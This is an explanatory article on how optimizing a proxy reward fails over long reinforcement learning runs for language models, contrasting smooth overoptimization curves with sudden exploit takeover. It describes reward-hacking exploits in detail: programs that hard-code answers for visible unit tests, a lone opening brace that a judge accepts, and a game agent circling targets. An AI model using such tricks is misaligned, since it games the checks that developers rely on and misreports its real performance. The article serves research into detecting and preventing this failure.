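# Gradual decline or sudden exploit: how optimizing a proxy reward fails over long reinforcement learning runs

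## Proxy rewards, true quality and two accounts of how they come apart

Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring its outputs and adjusting it to produce more like the ones that scored well. Developers use it late in a language model's training, once the model can write fluently and follow instructions, to improve it at things they can score, such as helpful conversation, mathematics and writing working code. The score is almost always a proxy for what the developers want, and a model trained against a proxy for long enough can keep scoring higher while its work gets worse.

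Researchers have described this failure in two ways. In one, true quality rises, peaks and then declines smoothly. In the other, the model happens to find a trick that earns the proxy reward without doing the task, and the trick comes to dominate its outputs within a short part of the run. A forecast of the next few thousand updates based on the first few hundred depends heavily on which description fits.

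### How an update works

Researchers call the model in training the *policy* and treat it as a probability distribution over responses. Given a request such as "write a function that returns the nth Fibonacci number", it assigns every possible program a probability, nearly always a tiny one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the basic training cycle. The policy writes several responses to each of many prompts, something scores them, and an optimizer adjusts the model's parameters slightly so that high-scoring responses become more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. One update from one batch of responses is called a *step*. A batch might hold 256 responses, eight for each of 32 prompts, and a run may last hundreds or thousands of steps.

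In symbols, a response y to a prompt x changes the parameters in proportion to

A · ∇ log π(y | x)

Here π(y | x) is the probability that the policy gives to the response, and the gradient ∇ log π(y | x) is the direction in parameter space that raises that probability. A, the *advantage*, measures how much better the response scored than the policy's responses usually do. The update makes the response more likely if A is positive and less likely if A is negative. The expression doesn't include the reason for a score, so a program written to solve the task and one written to exploit the scoring get the same A if they have the same score on the same prompt.

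Training algorithms differ a good deal in how they calculate the advantage, A. *Group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, compares each response with the others to the same prompt. It subtracts the group's mean score from the response's score, then divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose a group has eight responses, each scoring 1 for a pass or 0 for a fail. If only one passes, the mean is 0.125, the standard deviation is 0.33, and the passing response gets an advantage of about 2.6. If seven pass, each of them gets about 0.4. If all eight pass or all fail, every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes nothing. GRPO therefore strongly reinforces a lone success on a hard prompt, however it came about. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a synthesis of 58 studies, notes that GRPO amplifies whatever the checker accepts, including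 responses it accepts by mistake.

*Best-of-n sampling* uses the same kind of score without training the model. It draws n responses, such as 16 programs, and keeps the one with the highest score. Researchers often run it alongside reinforcement learning to isolate the effect of selecting by an imperfect score.

### Proxy reward and gold reward

The *proxy reward* is the score that training optimizes. It can come from a *reward model*, a second neural network trained on people's comparisons to score responses. It might give 1.3 to a clear explanation of opportunity cost and 0.4 to a muddled one. The proxy reward can also come from a *verifier*, which accepts or rejects a response. A verifier may be a short program that checks for the answer 77, a suite of unit tests, or a *judge*, a language model that compares the response with a reference answer. Some judges use a *rubric*, a list of criteria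 such as "mentions the correct dose". Verifier-based reinforcement learning, often called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), gives a reward when the response passes the check.

In an experiment, the *gold reward* is a measure that stands in for true quality and is never optimized in training. For the Fibonacci function, it could be the pass rate on several hundred hidden tests. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large reward model as the gold reward and trained smaller ones on its output, because collecting enough human labels would have cost too much. They acknowledge that this gold reward misses any mismatch between the labels and what people intend.

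*Overoptimization* occurs when proxy reward keeps rising while gold reward falls. Lambert distinguishes it from overfitting, where a model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. An overoptimized model may generalize well, but at the wrong task. Overoptimization is an example of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

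A policy can earn nearly the full proxy reward while getting almost every answer wrong. In one GRPO experiment in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), the verifier's acceptance rate rose from 69.5% to 99.4% while the share of correct answers fell from 30.5% to 2.2%, and all five repeats with different random seeds moved the same way. But more than half of the accepted answers were already wrong at the start, so the experiment provides evidence about how an existing exploit grows, but little about how a policy first finds one.

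To compare runs, researchers need a measure of how far training has gone. They can count training steps or measure the *KL distance* (Kullback-Leibler divergence) of the trained policy from its starting point. To calculate this distance, they take the logarithm of each response's current probability divided by its probability at the start, and average over responses the trained policy writes. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. If a policy now always gives one particular answer to a prompt, and at the start gave it one time in a thousand, the KL distance on that prompt is log 1000, or 6.9 nats. Gao and colleagues write their results in terms of d, the square root of the KL distance, which is 2.6 in this example. For best-of-n sampling, the KL distance is log n − (n − 1)/n, so choosing the best of a thousand responses gives a distance of 5.9 nats from the original policy. They also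 found that reinforcement learning moves the policy much further in KL distance than best-of-n does for a similar effect, so KL distance is a poor way to compare the two methods.

An *exploit* is a specific behaviour that earns proxy reward without doing the task, such as a program that recognizes the test inputs and returns stored answers. *Reward hacking* is earning proxy reward through exploits. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) observe in *Which Loopholes Get Found?* that training can reinforce an exploit only if the policy produces it and the verifier rewards it. An exploit's *propensity* is the rate at which the policy produces it, and its *false-positive rate* is the share of the resulting wrong answers that the verifier accepts. Its *exposure* is the expected number of rewarded exploits per step, which equals the propensity times the false-positive rate times the number of responses per step.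 If the policy writes stored-answer programs once in a thousand responses, the tests accept 80% of them and a step has 256 responses, the exposure is about 0.2, or one rewarded exploit every five steps. *Onset* is the step at which the exploit passes a stated share of responses, such as 5%.

### The rival predictions

The gradual account goes back to Gao and colleagues, who found that gold reward rises and then falls as the policy moves away from its starting point, following a curve that a simple formula fits closely. They attribute most of the fall to the reward model being less reliable on responses unlike those it was trained on. For example, if longer answers were usually better in its training data, it keeps rewarding length after length has stopped helping. Many small errors of this kind would add up to a gradual decline. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026)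 reports the same rise and fall with a weak verifier, where the policy peaked at step 200, but with a stronger verifier the policy kept improving to the last checkpoint.

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) gave the best-known statement of the sudden account in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They trained agents on faulty rewards in games and simulations. In some of these, true reward dropped sharply and with little warning as the agent switched to a different strategy, and they concluded that extrapolating visible trends would miss such cases. However, they mostly varied model size, and a sharp drop between a small network and a larger one does not show that true reward would drop as sharply within a single training run, for example between steps 500 and 550.

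*Faulty reward functions in the wild* (OpenAI, 2016) describes an older, classic example of an exploit. An agent in a boat-racing game circled a lagoon and repeatedly hit the same three targets, scoring on average 20% above human players without finishing the race. The example shows what the bad behaviour looks like, but not how quickly it emerged.

In their pure forms the accounts disagree on five things that an observer could check.

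| | Gradual decline | Sudden exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Gold reward over training | Rises, peaks and falls along one smooth curve | Rises or holds steady, then drops or stalls within a small part of the run |
| Spread between repeated runs | Small: runs against the same proxy peak at about the same KL distance | Large: onset varies, some runs never find an exploit, others find different ones |
| Bad outputs | Slightly worse across most prompts | One recognizable trick, often nearly word for word the same |
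| Warning beforehand | A gap between proxy and gold reward that opens early and widens | Little or none in the gold curve; perhaps a few early samples of the trick, or an audit showing that the verifier accepts it |
| Repair | A better proxy, fresh labels or an earlier stop | A check that blocks the trick, then a search for the next one |

The spread between runs deserves more attention, because a single run cannot reveal it. Gupta and Joshi cite a study by Li in which five of ten seeds collapsed against the same judge, so a curve averaged over all ten runs would describe none of them. Most of the wrong answers the judge accepted were empty. Lyu and colleagues also found that runs against one judge ended in different exploits, but they had planted the exploits in the starting policies at different rates, so the variety came from their design rather than chance.

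Repair also helps distinguish the two accounts, since blocking one exploit should do little to stop a general decline. Patching works, at least against the exploit it targets. When Lyu and colleagues blocked one exploit by rule, the exploit they had predicted took its place in three of four runs. Li prevented the collapses by hardening a judge against the false positives found so far, but a new search still found inputs that fooled the hardened judges between 8.75% and 31% of the time.

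### A coding model seen from outside

Lambert's example of a verifiable task is writing a Fibonacci function, which is checked with three unit tests: fib(0) should return 0, fib(1) should return 1 and fib(10) should return 55. A program that passes all three earns a reward of 1. His sample solution is a function that calls itself twice for every input above 1. It is correct and earns the same reward as a fast program, even though it would need about 40 billion calls to compute fib(50).

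Suppose a model trains on thousands of such problems, with a large hidden test suite as the gold reward (the figures here are invented). Under gradual decline, the policy first gets better at programming, and the hidden pass rate climbs from 50% to 62% by step 400. After that, most of the reward still to be gained comes from fitting the visible tests. The programs become slower on large inputs, handle negative numbers less reliably, and suppress errors they should report. The hidden pass rate falls to 58% at step 1,000 and 51% at step 2,000. An engineer who reads a sample finds most of the programs slightly worse than before, but would struggle to name one fault they share. A second run with a different seed looks much the same.

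Now suppose the prompts show the tests, and once in several thousand responses the starting policy writes a function that checks whether n is 0, 1 or 10 and returns 0, 1 or 55. Under the sudden account, the hidden pass rate climbs to 62% as before and stays there until around step 900, when these stored-answer programs start to multiply. By step 950 they make up four in five responses. The engineer can identify the fault after reading three programs. A second run might reach step 2,000 without developing this fault. Under both accounts the visible pass rate keeps rising, so an engineer who tracks only the proxy reward would see no sign of failure in either case.

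Whether real test suites allow either kind of failure is disputed. Lambert writes that models are robust to over-optimization in domains like this one. Gupta and Joshi collect considerable evidence against this general claim, including Zhang's study of MBPP, a standard set of short programming problems. MBPP's original tests accept 15.3% of the base-model programs that stricter tests reject. But inspection showed that only about half of those accepted programs were actually wrong, and when Zhang trained on the leaky tests, the training reward rose while accuracy on held-out problems did not change. The accepted errors did not increase over 800 steps. A loophole in a test suite therefore does not guarantee either kind of failure, because the policy must also be able to learn to exploit it consistently.

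Both accounts can also be true of the same run. The coding model could drift for 900 steps and then start using the stored-answer trick, or resume its drift after someone blocks the trick. Gao and colleagues, whose paper introduced the smooth account, allowed for this. They expected that more capable models might actively manipulate the proxy, perhaps with abrupt changes that break the fitted trends, and they advised caution in extrapolating. It is still unclear which process governs gold reward in long runs. Early measurements give information about a decline that has already begun, but may give none about an exploit that the policy has yet to produce.

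## How gold reward rises and falls smoothly as optimization is pushed

The best evidence for gradual decline comes from Gao and colleagues, who asked how far a developer can optimize against a reward model before quality suffers, and whether that point can be predicted. Many later studies copy their design.

### The experiment

The gold reward came from a 6-billion-parameter reward model that OpenAI had built for InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model. A language model wrote pairs of responses to ordinary instructions, and the response that the gold model scored higher was labeled as preferred. Gao and colleagues set aside a tenth of the resulting 100,000 comparisons for validation and used the rest to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters.

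They then optimized a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, by best-of-n sampling and by reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning runs used proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm from which GRPO derives. During optimization, they scored the responses with both the proxy and the gold model. They shifted the scores so that the starting policy averaged zero, and scaled the gold reward to a variance of 1.

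Two short formulas describe the rise and fall of gold reward. With d as the square root of the KL distance and R as the gold reward, they are

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The coefficient α determines the initial gain, and β determines how strongly the curve bends downwards. Both depend on the proxy, and researchers estimate them by fitting the curve to data.

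*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) had found that proxy reward rises in nearly a straight line when plotted against d, which is a reason to use d rather than the KL distance itself. If training changes the policy by a small amount δ, reward should change in proportion to δ, because the starting policy has not yet been optimized for reward and is unlikely to sit at a peak. KL distance grows with δ² for small changes, because it has its minimum, zero, at the starting policy. Its square root, d, therefore grows with δ, as reward does.

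### How well the formulas predict

Gao and colleagues settled on the best-of-n formula when they had data only up to n = 1,000. They then ran a new experiment up to n = 60,000, and the formula predicted the results well. This was a true advance prediction, but the extrapolation was much smaller in d, the square root of KL distance, than in n. KL distance grows only with the logarithm of n, so sixty times as many samples increased d by about 30%, from about 2.4 to 3.2.

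The reinforcement learning formula was tested less strictly. The researchers chose its form after seeing all the data, then fitted the coefficients to the early part of each curve and checked the fit against the rest. The formula's slope is also infinite at d = 0, so it probably fails near the start of training. Replacing log d with log(1 + d) would fix this, but that version extrapolated substantially worse. They also tried replacing log d with a power of d. The best fits used very small powers, which behave almost like a logarithm, and the extra coefficient helped little.

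In reinforcement learning, a single value of α works for every proxy size, while β falls smoothly as the proxy gets larger. In best-of-n, both coefficients change smoothly with proxy size. Training the proxy on more comparisons also helps, though less regularly, and proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons hardly beat chance.

Surprisingly, policy size made little difference. A 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold reward and gained less than the 1.2-billion-parameter one, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL distance, with nearly the same gap between proxy and gold scores. The comparison included only these two sizes, so it could have missed a trend across a wider range.

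### Where the peak falls

The peak of the reinforcement learning curve follows from the formula by calculus. The slope is

dR/dd = α − β − β log d

Setting this to zero gives the distance at which gold reward peaks:

d* = exp(α/β − 1)

At the peak, log d* = α/β − 1, so the bracket in the formula equals β and the peak height is βd*. Gold reward returns to its starting level when log d = α/β, at e (about 2.7) times d*. The best-of-n curve is a parabola that peaks at α/(2β), so it returns to its starting level at exactly twice that distance.

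For example, if α = 1 and β = 0.3, gold reward peaks at about 3.1 when d ≈ 10.3 and falls back to zero at d ≈ 28.

Developers count steps, so the next task is to convert d into steps. Gao and colleagues found that KL distance grows roughly as the square of the number of steps when there is no KL penalty, a term in the reward that charges the policy for moving away from its starting point. This means that d grows roughly in proportion to steps. If each step adds 0.01 to d (an invented rate), the example becomes:

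| Step | d | KL distance (nats) | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 400 | 4 | 16 | 2.34 |
| 700 | 7 | 49 | 2.91 |
| 1,031 | 10.3 | 106 | 3.09 |
| 1,400 | 14 | 196 | 2.92 |
| 2,000 | 20 | 400 | 2.03 |
| 2,803 | 28 | 786 | 0 |
| 3,500 | 35 | 1,225 | −2.33 |

The curve is very flat near its peak. Gold reward stays within 6% of its maximum between steps 700 and 1,400, so stopping a few hundred steps early or late makes little difference. The decline also speeds up slowly. The slope is −β log(d/d*), so it depends only on how far the policy has moved (d) relative to how far it had moved at the peak (d*). At step 2,000, another 50 steps lower gold reward by about 0.1. The formula cannot produce a plateau followed by a collapse for any values of α and β.

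The location of the peak is much more sensitive because it depends exponentially on α/β. If a larger proxy lowered β from 0.3 to 0.25 and left α at 1, the peak would move from step 1,031 to about step 2,009 and its height would rise from 3.1 to 5.0.

A KL penalty makes KL distance level off during training, so KL distance no longer converts simply to training steps. In these experiments, the penalty did not change the gold reward at a given KL distance, so its effect resembled early stopping. This result may depend on the training settings.

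### Why the curve bends

Gao and colleagues explain the shape mainly with two categories from David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant's classification of Goodhart effects.

*Regressional Goodhart* is selection on noise. Suppose the proxy score of a response is its gold reward X plus an independent error Z, with both normally distributed. Among responses with proxy score s, the average gold reward is

E[X] + (s − E[X] − E[Z]) · Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

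If gold reward has variance 1, the error has variance 0.5 and both have mean zero, the ratio of gold variance to proxy variance is 2/3. A response that scores 3 on the proxy then has an expected gold reward of 2 and an expected error of 1. Training a policy to seek high proxy scores therefore increases both gold reward and error.

Under these assumptions, gold reward always rises with the proxy score, but more slowly. Such noise can therefore explain why the proxy overestimates gold reward, but not why gold reward falls. Proxy scores grow roughly linearly with d, so the difference between the slope of that line and α is interpreted as the amount of regressional Goodhart.

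They attribute the fall to *extremal Goodhart*, in which a proxy becomes unreliable on unfamiliar responses, as in the earlier example of length. They expect this to account for most of the β term. It would also explain why β shrinks smoothly as proxies get larger, if larger reward models remain accurate over a wider range. They did not test this explanation directly, for instance by measuring proxy accuracy at each distance and checking that its decline reproduces β.

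Independent noise can do more damage when its distribution has heavy tails, meaning that extreme errors are much more common than under a normal or exponential distribution. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved that if the error is independent and light-tailed and true quality has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty lets true quality rise without bound. If the error is sufficiently heavy-tailed, selecting ever higher proxy scores brings average true quality back to where it started, because nearly all of the highest scores are due to error. The resulting policy can stay very close to the initial policy in KL distance.

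Kwa and colleagues then examined two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The scores looked mostly light-tailed, so the errors probably were too. This favours Gao and colleagues' explanation over heavy-tailed noise, at least for reward models like these. But Kwa and colleagues' reassuring theorem requires errors to be independent of quality, which they say is unlikely for real errors.

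### Why the curve is smooth

Part of the smoothness comes from averaging over prompts. Gao and colleagues show the best-of-n answers to a single riddle, "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With ten samples, the answer with the highest proxy score is "A sponge", which is correct and has a gold score of 0.48. With a hundred, it is an answer about tornadoes (−0.34), with 3,000 a sentence on bore holes (0.27), and with 30,000 one on potholes (0.55). The proxy score never falls as n grows, but the gold score jumps up and down. The curve becomes smooth only after averaging over many prompts, whose jumps come at different values of n.

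Best-of-n sampling also helps keep the curve smooth. It can multiply the probability of any response by at most n, so even a very bad response with a very high proxy score becomes common only gradually as n grows.

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) prove in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* that, as n grows in best-of-n sampling, the average gold reward either moves in one direction throughout or changes direction exactly once. They compare the problem to an auction, where the winner is often the bidder who overestimated the item's value most. Similarly, a larger n makes the winning response more likely to be one that the proxy overrates.

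However, they state the theorem for any bounded gold reward, and it does not hold that generally. Suppose a response is good if its proxy score is in the top 10% but not the top 1%, or in the top 0.1%, and bad otherwise. Best-of-n then returns a good response 73% of the time at n = 25, 30% at n = 250 and 63% at n = 1,000, so the curve rises, falls and rises again. The single hump does follow if gold reward itself changes direction only once as the proxy score rises. That seems plausible for a reward model that gradually loses accuracy, and less so for one with separate pockets of error.

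Unlike best-of-n sampling, reinforcement learning has no fixed limit on how much it can raise a response's probability, and each step starts from the policy that the previous step produced. Smooth best-of-n curves are therefore weak evidence about how smoothly gold reward will change over a long training run. Reinforcement learning curves are stronger evidence, but there are far fewer of them.

### Later support

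Reward models trained on human preferences also become less reliable as optimization continues. Bai and colleagues split their human comparisons into two halves and trained a reward model on each. They optimized policies against the first model and used the second only for measurement. The two models' scores agreed closely early in training but drifted apart later, with the second model giving lower scores. Larger reward models were more robust. This test would miss any mistakes the two models share.

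Coste, Anwar and colleagues adopted the gold-model design in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023). They also describe true reward improving at first and then often regressing as a policy is optimized against a fixed learned reward model.

The same shape appears in methods that have no separate reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) and similar methods train the policy directly on pairs of responses, raising the probability of the preferred response relative to the other. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained models with 1 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using three such methods and seven strengths of KL constraint. Their gold measure was how often GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to the one in the dataset. This win rate rose and then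 fell as KL distance increased. In the 6.9-billion-parameter runs with looser constraints, it was usually highest after a quarter of the data, about 180 of 720 updates.

They fitted the reinforcement learning formula to the win rates, and its error was half that of a quadratic in KL distance. But a quadratic in d, the shape of the best-of-n formula, fitted about as well. The results therefore support a smooth rise and fall as d grows without settling whether the reinforcement learning or best-of-n formula describes it, and the two formulas diverge at large distances. The fits also combine runs with different constraints, each measured at only five points, so a sharp drop between two points would look much like a gradual one.

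Recent experiments with judges had more mixed results. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) had policies write stories in pairs, and a judge chose the better one for the policy to learn from. Their gold reward was a larger judge trained on Reddit votes, whose judgments they converted into Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. One policy reached 803 Elo, then fell to 501 by step 460. But several of the best runs were at or near their highest rating when measurement ended, so it is unknown whether or when they would have declined.

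In these experiments, larger policies peaked earlier when the judges reasoned before answering. The policy with 8 billion parameters peaked at about step 130, the one with 4 billion at about step 320, and the two smaller ones near the end. This suggests that a peak measured on a small policy may be a poor guide to when a larger one will peak. The result does not strictly contradict the finding of Gao and colleagues, who compared peaks by KL distance and used a different kind of reward model.

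### How much a limited set of comparisons can buy

The original formulas do not say how the amount of preference data limits the gain. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derived a limit for a simplified model in which the gold rewards of possible responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K nats, the average gain is at most

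σ √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where p is the share of responses that are relevant to a given prompt.

The two terms come from separate arguments. A policy that starts with no information about reward can raise its average by at most σ√(2K) if it moves K nats. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses and reveal nothing about the others. The policy can therefore do no better than pick the best of roughly 2pM relevant responses, and the largest of N normal draws is about σ√(2 log N) above the mean. A constructed policy achieves a gain of the same order, √min{log M, K}, so the limit is close to the best possible.

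A developer's KL budget should therefore grow only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, M. Moving further brings no additional gain and risks overoptimization. More data helps very slowly, since going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √log M by only 40%.

The experiments testing how peak gold reward depends on the amount of data, M, used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. For the smallest proxy with noiseless labels, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. Plain log M explained 99.0%, and did slightly better than √log M when the labels were noisy. Results for the larger proxies supported √log M more clearly. The experiments therefore establish that returns to data are roughly logarithmic, but provide only modest evidence for the square root.

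The experiments used best-of-n and *exponential tilting*, which reweights a fixed pool of responses in favour of those with high proxy scores. They did not train a policy. The starting policy wrote all 8,192 responses for each test prompt, so neither method could reach a response outside that pool. The theory also gives a ceiling that levels off, and does not predict the shape of a decline. In its construction, the proxy is the best estimate that the comparisons allow, and optimizing it never lowers gold reward. Gold reward falls only if the proxy is systematically wrong about the responses it favours, which fits the extremal explanation of β.

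### What the setting leaves out

The gold reward in all of these experiments is itself a model, so it may miss some of the same flaws as the proxies. Gao and colleagues list correlation between reward models as a reason their results might not transfer to human judgement. A gold score can also miss repetition that a reader would notice within a few stories. In one of Raychev and colleagues' settings, 94% of the stories written at the peak of gold reward opened with the same line.

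The proxy also stayed fixed during each run, whereas developers often collect new comparisons and retrain it. Gao and colleagues extended their formula to cover retraining by assuming that α and β stay the same and that distances add up across rounds. Under these assumptions, splitting a total distance d into k rounds, each with a fresh reward model, adds βd log k to the final gold reward. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) ran four rounds of 6,000 PPO steps each with a small policy. Overoptimization shrank as the reward models improved, but some remained after the fourth round, and for most methods the gains tapered off after the third. This slowing is consistent with a logarithm, although a constant β is doubtful because the reward models were improving.

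Gao and colleagues considered their policies too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, so the absence of such behaviour in their curves is weak evidence about stronger models.

They also gave the policy very little to exploit. It wrote a single reply to an instruction, and a neural network gave the reply a graded score. The policy had no unit tests to special-case and no files to edit, so it could not have earned full reward by tampering with the program that checked its work.

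## How training finds a rare exploit and amplifies it

A reinforcement learning run samples each batch of responses from the policy as updated on the previous batch. If an exploit earns reward in one step, it becomes slightly more common in the next. Over many steps, an exploit that starts in one response in ten thousand can spread to nearly all of them.

At first, the policy rarely writes the program that returns stored answers for the three visible Fibonacci tests, so most batches contain no example of it. When one does appear, it passes the tests and gets a positive advantage, so the update raises the probability of that program and usually of similar programs. The next example then appears a little sooner. The policy needs no information about the tests' weakness for this to happen, because random sampling produces the first example and the reward reinforces it.

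How long the process takes depends on how strongly an update affects a response that the policy rarely produces. Two simple equations give very different durations.

### Two growth equations

Suppose that on some prompt the policy uses the exploit with probability p and otherwise makes an honest attempt, and that the exploit earns Δ more reward on average. The policy stores one number, a *logit*, for each option, and softmax turns these numbers into probabilities. The exploit's logit minus the honest attempt's logit is the log-odds of the exploit, log(p/(1 − p)).

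Under plain policy gradient, each logit changes in proportion to the option's probability times its advantage, as Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* derives for simple simulated policies. The policy's average reward is pΔ above that of an honest attempt, so the exploit has an advantage of (1 − p)Δ and an honest attempt has −pΔ. After multiplying by the probabilities, the exploit's logit rises at a rate of p(1 − p)Δ and the other falls at the same rate. The log-odds therefore rise at 2p(1 − p)Δ, and the exploit's share grows as

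dp/dt = 2Δ p²(1 − p)²

Here t is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. The square appears because the policy seldom samples a rare exploit and because any given rise in log-odds adds little to a small probability. An exploit with a small starting share p₀ needs a time t of about 1/(2Δp₀) to become common, so one that is ten times rarer takes ten times as long.

*Natural gradient* methods measure the size of an update by how far it moves the policy's probabilities, instead of how far it moves the parameters. For a softmax policy this removes the sampling probability from the update, and each logit simply changes at the rate of its advantage. The log-odds then rise at (1 − p)Δ + pΔ = Δ, whatever the exploit's share, which gives

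dp/dt = Δ p(1 − p)

Biologists call this the replicator equation, which describes how a type spreads when it leaves more offspring than its rivals. The escape time is now about log(1/p₀)/Δ, so making the exploit ten times rarer adds only a fixed delay of 2.3/Δ.

### Why steady growth looks sudden

Suppose the replicator equation holds, the exploit starts at 0.01% of responses, and its log-odds rise by 0.1 per step. With 256 responses in a batch, the run goes as follows.

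| Step | Log-odds | Exploit share | Expected exploits in the batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −9.2 | 0.01% | 0.03 |
| 20 | −7.2 | 0.07% | 0.2 |
| 40 | −5.2 | 0.5% | 1.4 |
| 60 | −3.2 | 3.9% | 10 |
| 80 | −1.2 | 23% | 59 |
| 100 | 0.8 | 69% | 176 |
| 120 | 2.8 | 94% | 241 |

The share of responses that use the exploit takes about 46 steps to go from 0.01% to 1% and about 44 to go from 10% to 90%. The log-odds rise at the same rate throughout, but the first increase changes about 1% of responses and the second changes 80%. On a plot, gold reward would look normal until around step 60 and then collapse. The exploit's log-odds would follow a straight line from the start, but measuring a share of 0.01% takes tens of thousands of responses and a detector that already recognizes the exploit.

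The contrast is far greater with plain policy gradient. If the learning rate is set so that the rise from 10% to 90% again takes 44 steps, the rise from 0.01% to 1% takes about 16,400 steps, and the visible takeover would fill less than 0.3% of the run.

Forecasts therefore depend heavily on which equation is used. While an exploit is very rare, real training is probably closer to plain policy gradient. At a share of 0.01%, a batch of 256 contains an exploit about once every 39 steps. For the log-odds to rise by 0.1 per step on average, that one example would have to raise them by 3.9, multiplying the odds by about 50. A single rewarded response is unlikely to do this at the small learning rates that developers use. The runs by Lyu and colleagues also support this view, because onset came later in almost exact proportion as exposure fell, though the researchers had raised the exploits' starting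 rates by fine-tuning.

### What a shared network changes

Both equations give each option its own logit, so that rewarding one response affects another only because probabilities must add up to 1. In a neural network all responses depend on the same parameters. Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, write the effect of response j on response i as

Δ log π(i) ≈ η Aⱼ Kᵢⱼ

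where η is the learning rate, Aⱼ is the reward signal for response j, and Kᵢⱼ is the dot product of the two responses' gradients. If Kᵢⱼ is positive, rewarding j also makes i likelier. If it is negative, rewarding j makes i less likely.

An exploit can therefore become more likely before the policy has ever produced it. If training rewards programs that handle special cases first, programs consisting only of special cases may become more likely too. This is one way the exploit's probability could grow faster than plain policy gradient predicts. Training on honest solutions can also lower that probability.

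Huang and colleagues also used K to test whether similar responses move together. They had a language model sort correct solutions to competition mathematics problems by method. K was much more positive for pairs that used the same method than for pairs that used different methods, where it was weak or negative. This gives some support to treating a family of similar responses as one option with a single share p, as the growth equations do. But they measured only correct solutions, and an exploit such as a lone opening brace may behave differently.

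The equations also assume a fixed reward gap, Δ. In practice, the gap shrinks as the policy learns to solve more problems without the exploit, and grows if the policy finds a version of the exploit that the verifier accepts more often. Optimizers also rescale updates. The equations are therefore more useful for explaining the shape of a takeover than for predicting when it will happen, and neither can reliably predict the step from a starting probability.

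### Honest learning can delay an exploit

Geodesic simulated a policy with three options. It could fail and get a reward of 0, attempt the task honestly and get 0.8 on average, or use an exploit and always get 1. When the honest attempt and the exploit started out equally likely, the policy learned to use the exploit. When the exploit started out much rarer, the policy first learned to do the task. But because the exploit's reward was still 0.2 higher on average, the policy switched to it after enough further training.

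While the policy is learning the task, the exploit can become rarer. Suppose 60% of responses are honest attempts, 0.1% are exploits and the rest are failures. The average reward is about 0.48, so the exploit has the largest advantage. But the policy samples honest attempts 600 times as often, so their logit rises much faster and the exploit's share falls by almost 4% per unit of training time. The share starts to grow again once honest attempts have replaced most of the failures. Under the replicator equation, the exploit's share would have grown throughout, because every response with an above-average reward gains share.

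A falling exploit rate early in a run is therefore weak evidence that training has selected against the exploit. Whether the exploit still earns more than an average response matters more. If the policy came to solve 95% of problems honestly and the verifier accepted the exploit only 90% of the time, training would make the exploit less frequent. Raising the honest solve rate and making the verifier stricter both reduce the exploit's reward advantage, and either can eliminate it.

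Geodesic also compared these smooth predictions with simulations that drew a limited number of samples at each step. Simulated runs with identical starting points ended in different places, depending on what the policy happened to sample first. For some starting points, the smooth equations predicted honest behaviour, but some sampled runs ended in the exploit. In a simpler case, with two options that gave the same reward, results varied more with small batches and a high learning rate.

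This could explain much of the variation in onset between repeated training runs. If an exploit makes up 0.01% of responses, there is an 8% chance that 100 batches of 256 responses contain no example of it, while another run may produce one in its first batch. Geodesic presents the simulations as an aid to intuition, not as proof that language models behave this way.

### How GRPO amplifies a lone success

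GRPO adds a further push by dividing each advantage by the standard deviation of its group. In a group of eight responses, let q be the share that the verifier accepts. An accepted response scores 1 − q above the group's mean, and the sample standard deviation is √(8q(1 − q)/7). Its advantage is therefore

√(7(1 − q)/(8q))

If only one of the eight responses passes, the pass rate q is 1/8 and that response gets an advantage of about 2.5. If six pass, q is 6/8 and each passing response gets about 0.54. Both figures use the sample variance, which divides by seven rather than eight. An accepted exploit on a hard prompt can therefore get more than four times the advantage it would get on an easy one.

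An exploit also competes with fewer correct honest answers on hard prompts. One judge that Lyu and colleagues audited accepted a lone opening brace on 63% of problems. Their untrained policy solved about 17% of the problems in a hard set and 76% in an easy set. The brace is therefore much more likely than an honest attempt to be rewarded on the hard problems, but less likely on the easy ones, where training should make it less common. If the policy never solves a prompt honestly, a group without an exploit has eight equal scores and contributes nothing to training, so the policy can learn only the exploit from that prompt.

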